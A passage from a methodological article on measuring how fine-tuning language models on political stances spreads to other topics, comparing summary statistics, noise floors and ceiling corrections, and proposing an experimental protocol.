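| Immigration | +0.60 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Religion | +0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Training on religion moved stances on the economy 0.30 to the right and stances on immigration 0.30 to the left. The signed mean effect on other topics is zero because these shifts cancel out, but training on religion has the largest effect of the three topics when measured by the root mean square.

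The root mean square, which Zhang and colleagues use, avoids the cancellation but loses the direction, so it would also be 0.30 if both topics had moved right or both had moved left. It also gives extra weight to large shifts, so one topic that moves by 0.40 while three others stay still produces the same 0.20 as four topics that each move by 0.20.

The square of the root mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance of the off-topic shifts. Readers can therefore calculate the root mean square if a study publishes the mean and standard deviation, but they cannot recover the direction of the average shift from the root mean square alone.

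### When the ratio misleads

A ratio has no units, which makes it tempting for comparing studies. But it hides the size of the effect, since shifts of 0.02 and 0.04 give the same ratio as shifts of 0.40 and 0.80. It also becomes unstable when the on-topic shift is small. These are the summaries for Llama-2 after right-wing training, calculated from the label shares that Chen and colleagues published:

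| Trained on | On-topic shift | Signed off-topic mean | Root mean square | Mean / on-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Economy | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Gender | 1.12 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Immigration | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Race | 1.34 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Science | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 2.09 |

Training on science appears to have moved the model's stance on other topics twice as far as its stance on science. The likely reason is that the science training data leaned only weakly to the right. GPT-4 wrote the "right-leaning" answers but later labelled 64 percent of them neutral and only 35 percent right-wing. Their stance score was +0.34, and the trained model scored the same on science questions, so it could hardly have moved further by imitating them.

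For the other five topics, too, the model's final score on the trained topic was within 0.02 of the score of its training answers. The on-topic shift in this experiment therefore nearly equals the gap between the model's starting score and the score of the training answers. Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test questions for the trained topic, so the model may partly have been repeating answers it had learned.

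Holding some questions on the trained topic out of training gives the ratio a fairer denominator. Graham and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1. On their scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), training on right-leaning economics moved the model by -0.26 on new economics questions and by -0.21 on other subjects, a ratio of about 0.8. This ratio isn't really comparable with the one for Llama-2, which appears to show much less spread, because the models, judges and test questions all differ.

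### Breadth and amplification

Graham and colleagues also count how many categories moved. For each test prompt, they subtract the original model's average score over five answers from the trained model's average. They then average these differences within a category, such as criminal justice or health:

breadth = number of categories whose average shift differs reliably from zero

Breadth is the number of categories with a reliable shift, meaning one whose 95 percent interval excludes zero. Right-leaning and balanced economics both had a breadth of 10 out of 10 political categories, although the average shift for balanced economics was only a quarter as large (-0.05 compared with -0.20). Breadth does not measure the size of the effect, and with enough prompts even a trivial shift will count as reliable.

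The number of affected categories also depends on how researchers divide the topics, since splitting criminal justice into policing, sentencing and prisons could turn one affected category into three. It also varies with the model used as the judge. After right-leaning training on answers in a chatbot's usual tone, ratings by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each showed reliable shifts in all ten categories, while ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed them in six.

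Breadth is more useful with a minimum effect size, because even very small shifts can have intervals that exclude zero. Economics training moved GPT-4.1 by only -0.02 or +0.05 on hobbies and practical skills, yet both intervals exclude zero. A sensible rule is to count a political category only if its whole interval lies more than 0.05 from zero. Under that rule, the right-leaning and left-leaning versions still have a breadth of 10, but the balanced version falls to 2 (criminal justice and the environment).

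Amplification compares fine-tuning with a few-shot prompt, which here contains five of the training examples:

amplification = shift after fine-tuning - shift with the few-shot prompt

On criminal justice, right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1 by -0.31, while the prompt moved it by +0.11. The amplification is the difference, -0.42, which is larger in magnitude than the fine-tuning effect. With left-leaning economics, the shifts were +0.18 from training and +0.19 from the prompt, so the amplification is about zero even though the stance spread substantially with both methods. The difference alone would look the same if neither method had any effect.

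The wording of the few-shot prompt also affects the result. Graham and colleagues note that removing the instruction to apply the examples' perspective to all topics weakens the prompt's effect, which would make fine-tuning appear to amplify more. A study should therefore publish both shifts and the exact prompt along with the amplification.

### How much room a score has

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored -0.78 on race in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Since the scale runs from -1 to +1, the model could move only 0.22 points to the left but 1.78 to the right. Comparing raw shifts would almost inevitably make right-wing training look more powerful on this topic.

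One correction divides each shift by the room available in its direction:

- for a shift to the right, shift / (1 - starting score)
- for a shift to the left, shift / (1 + starting score)

For Llama-3.1-8B on race, a shift of 0.445 to the right or 0.055 to the left would use 25 percent of the room available in that direction.

Correcting for the available room can reverse a conclusion about which stances spread more. In the Llama-2 results from Chen and colleagues, the average off-topic shift was larger after right-wing training (0.54) than after left-wing training (-0.42), but left-wing training used an average of 70 percent of the available room and right-wing training only about 35 percent. For example, training on race moved Llama-2's stance on gender 0.90 to the right or 0.16 to the left, but the model had so little room to move left that the smaller shift used 72 percent of it, while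 the larger shift used 50 percent of the room to the right.

This doesn't prove that left-wing stances spread more easily. Many of the right-wing training answers about gender, race and science were close to neutral, which would also limit how far they could shift a model's stance. And the correction has a serious weakness near the ends of the scale, where it divides by a small number and magnifies chance variation.

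With 100 questions and only two labels, a score of -0.78 means 89 left-wing answers and 11 right-wing ones. If the answers vary independently, testing the same model twice would typically produce scores about 0.09 apart. That difference is 5 percent of the distance the score could move to the right, but 40 percent of the distance it could move to the left. For a model that starts at -0.98, changing a single answer from right-wing to left-wing moves the score to -1, the left end of the scale.

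The correction also gives different results for a shift and its reverse. Moving from -0.78 to 0 uses 44 percent of the available room, whereas moving from 0 back to -0.78 uses 78 percent.

Log-odds avoid that problem. For answers with two labels, they are the logarithm of the number of right-wing answers divided by the number of left-wing ones. If 11 percent of a model's answers are right-wing, a fall to 5.5 percent is as large in log-odds as a rise to about 21 percent. On the ordinary scale, these shifts are 0.11 to the left and 0.20 to the right. But log-odds are undefined for a model with no right-wing answers, and researchers must still decide how to count neutral ones.

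*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of methods that change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, corrects only the intended effect, dividing it by the remaining room. It deliberately reports unintended effects as raw amounts of drift. A similar compromise is reasonable for political tests, where the raw shift and the starting score should come first and the corrected figure can be added if the score has plenty of room, say at least 0.5 points.

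### Recalculating the 20 percent reduction

Zhang and colleagues report that freezing the "general" political neurons during training reduces the spread to other topics by 20 percent on average. Their tables give a root mean square for each model and training topic. Averaging over the six topics produces these results:

| Model | Ordinary training | Neurons frozen | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Reduction stated in the paper |
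|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.207 | 33% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.379 | 0.227 | 0.152 | 40% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.559 | 0.361 | 0.198 | 35% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.517 | 0.318 | 0.199 | 38% | 19.9% |

For three of the models, the stated percentage is the absolute drop multiplied by 100, allowing for rounding. These percentages understate the result, because a fall from 0.629 to 0.422 is a relative reduction of about a third. The stated percentage for Llama-3.2-3B matches neither the absolute drop in its table (0.152) nor the relative drop (40 percent).

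The averages also combine very different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the neurons reduced the spread from crime by 49 percent and the spread from science by only 8 percent. The 33 percent average gives more weight to topics that had more spread to begin with. Weighting the six training topics equally gives 31 percent. Either method is defensible if the study states which one it used.

In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and topic, freezing random neurons rather than political ones changed the root mean square by no more than 0.073 from its value under ordinary training. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B trained on race, where it rose from 0.517 to 0.717. That difference of 0.200 is about as large as the average benefit of freezing the political neurons. One run of each kind is not enough to tell whether those random neurons happened to matter or whether two training runs can simply differ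 this much.

### How large a shift appears by chance

A root mean square can't be negative, so random errors push it up instead of cancelling out. Even if training has no effect, the result will be above zero. If every answer scores +1 or -1, the average score is m and each topic has q questions, the expected result is roughly:

noise floor = √(2 × (1 - m²) / q)

The term 1 - m² is the variance of a single answer, and dividing it by q gives the variance of a topic score. The factor of 2 is there because the shift is the difference between two uncertain scores.

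Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions per topic, and Llama-3.1-8B's average starting score was close to -0.5. These values give a noise floor of √(2 × 0.75 / 100), or about 0.12. With 400 questions, it would be 0.06. The signed mean has no such floor because it would average zero under the same conditions. Its standard error over five off-topic topics would be about 0.05.

Most of the published values are far above 0.12, so chance can't explain the spread as a whole. Chance matters more for the small values measured after freezing neurons. Llama-3.2-3B starts closer to zero, where answers vary more, so its noise floor is about 0.14. Its root mean square after race training with frozen neurons was 0.152, only slightly above that floor, which is little evidence that any spread remains.

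Subtracting the squared noise floor from the squared result and taking the square root gives a rough correction. With a floor of 0.12, an observed 0.30 becomes 0.27, and an observed 0.15 becomes 0.09. The correction is proportionally larger for small values, so noise tends to make a method that reduces spread look less effective than it is.

The figure of 0.12 assumes that answers vary independently between the two tests, even when the questions are the same, so it may overstate the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides noise into prediction noise, which comes from differences between a model's answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always gives left-wing answers to the same 75 questions and right-wing answers to the other 25. Its score is -0.5, and asking the same questions again will give the same score,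 so the noise floor is zero. If it instead gives a left-wing answer to each question with a probability of 75 percent, the noise floor is 0.12.

The simplest way to estimate the actual noise floor is to test the untouched model twice and calculate the root mean square difference between the two sets of scores. This doesn't capture variation between training runs, which can only be measured by training the model more than once.

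An error in the starting scores is especially serious because every row of the matrix uses them. If the first test places a model 0.10 too far left on race, every trained version will seem to have moved 0.10 further right on race than it did. It would then look as if training on any topic shifts the model's stance on race. Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting several times as many answers from the original model as from each trained version.

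### A protocol for measuring spread

These steps would deal with most of the problems in the existing experiments:

1. Before training, fix the topics, the issues in each topic and the smallest shift that matters. Have people who won't see the results decide which topics are related, question by question.
2. Hold back some questions on each trained topic, and calculate the on-topic shift from those.
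3. For each topic, train left-wing, right-wing and balanced versions with matching data and settings.
4. Repeat every training run at least five times with a different random starting point and order of examples.
5. Test the untouched model twice with the same prompts.
6. Include non-political questions and a test of general ability.
7. Score both written answers and fixed choices.
8. Publish the starting scores and the full matrix for each version, with the neutral answers and refusals.

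The directional effect is half the difference between the left-wing and right-wing versions' shifts, and the shared effect is the average of those shifts. The two sports-team versions that Terry trained would each have a substantial root mean square, but their directional effect would be small because their answers were so similar.

The common effect, which averages the shifts after right-leaning and left-leaning training, cannot replace a measurement of balanced training. In Gemma 3, right-leaning economics shifted the score by -0.04 and left-leaning economics by +0.09, an average of about +0.02, but balanced economics shifted it by -0.06. A false common effect can also appear when a model's score starts near one end of the scale, because the score has less room to move in that direction.

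Testing unrelated topics separately from related ones can give clearer evidence of whether an effect spreads. Graham and colleagues tested eight everyday categories, such as food, leisure and technology habits, as well as ten political ones. Economics training that favoured one side moved the everyday answers towards that side by an average of about 0.13, while balanced economics training hardly moved them. The everyday categories give better evidence of spread than the political ones because the original model was already near the midpoint on them. Learning to give balanced answers could move a left-leaning political answer towards the middle, but it could not move a neutral answer about food to the right.

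A second scoring method is useful because it can give a different result from the first. Training Gemma on the answers of a classical-music snob moved its written answers slightly to the left, by 0.01, according to GPT-4.1's ratings. But when Gemma had to choose between fixed answers, its share of left-wing choices fell by 0.12. Training on pseudoscientific advice about food safety produced almost the same disagreement between the two methods. A study that used only one of them would have reported either no clear shift or a sizeable shift to the right, depending on the method.

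The ability test checks whether training damaged the model. GPT-4.1's score on a set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original after every kind of political training, so its new answers probably don't come from a general breakdown. The explanations that Terry collected from the sports models can also reveal damage. One version that had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 sometimes explained that the answer should have been 9. A shift matrix would still show that rating as a large move to the right.

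Training settings need to match across datasets because more intensive training can spread a stance further. In Gemma, left-wing choices fell by 0.12 after four passes through the right-leaning economics data and by 0.18 after eight. If one dataset gets four passes and another gets eight, a difference in spread may come from the number of passes rather than the content.

Resampling is a practical way to estimate uncertainty for all these measures. A program randomly draws training runs, with replacement, and then draws issues within each topic in the same way. It uses the same issues for the scores before and after training and keeps all the answers on an issue together, as in a clustered standard error. It then recalculates the matrix and its summaries. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Because resampling adds more noise, the interval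 for a root mean square will be too high. It is better to check whether the root mean square exceeds the values from repeated tests of the model before training.

The number of training runs limits the precision of the estimate. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.10, a study with one run has a standard error of at least 0.10, however many prompts it uses. Five runs reduce the error from variation between runs to about 0.045.

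Repeating the training is practical for small models. Training three versions for each of six topics, with five runs of each version, produces 90 models. Graham and colleagues trained 16 versions of Gemma, which has 12 billion parameters, in about 1.3 hours on one specialised processor. At that rate, 90 would take a little over seven hours. Larger datasets would take longer, and testing the models would add more time, but the computing required is not a good reason to rely on a single run.
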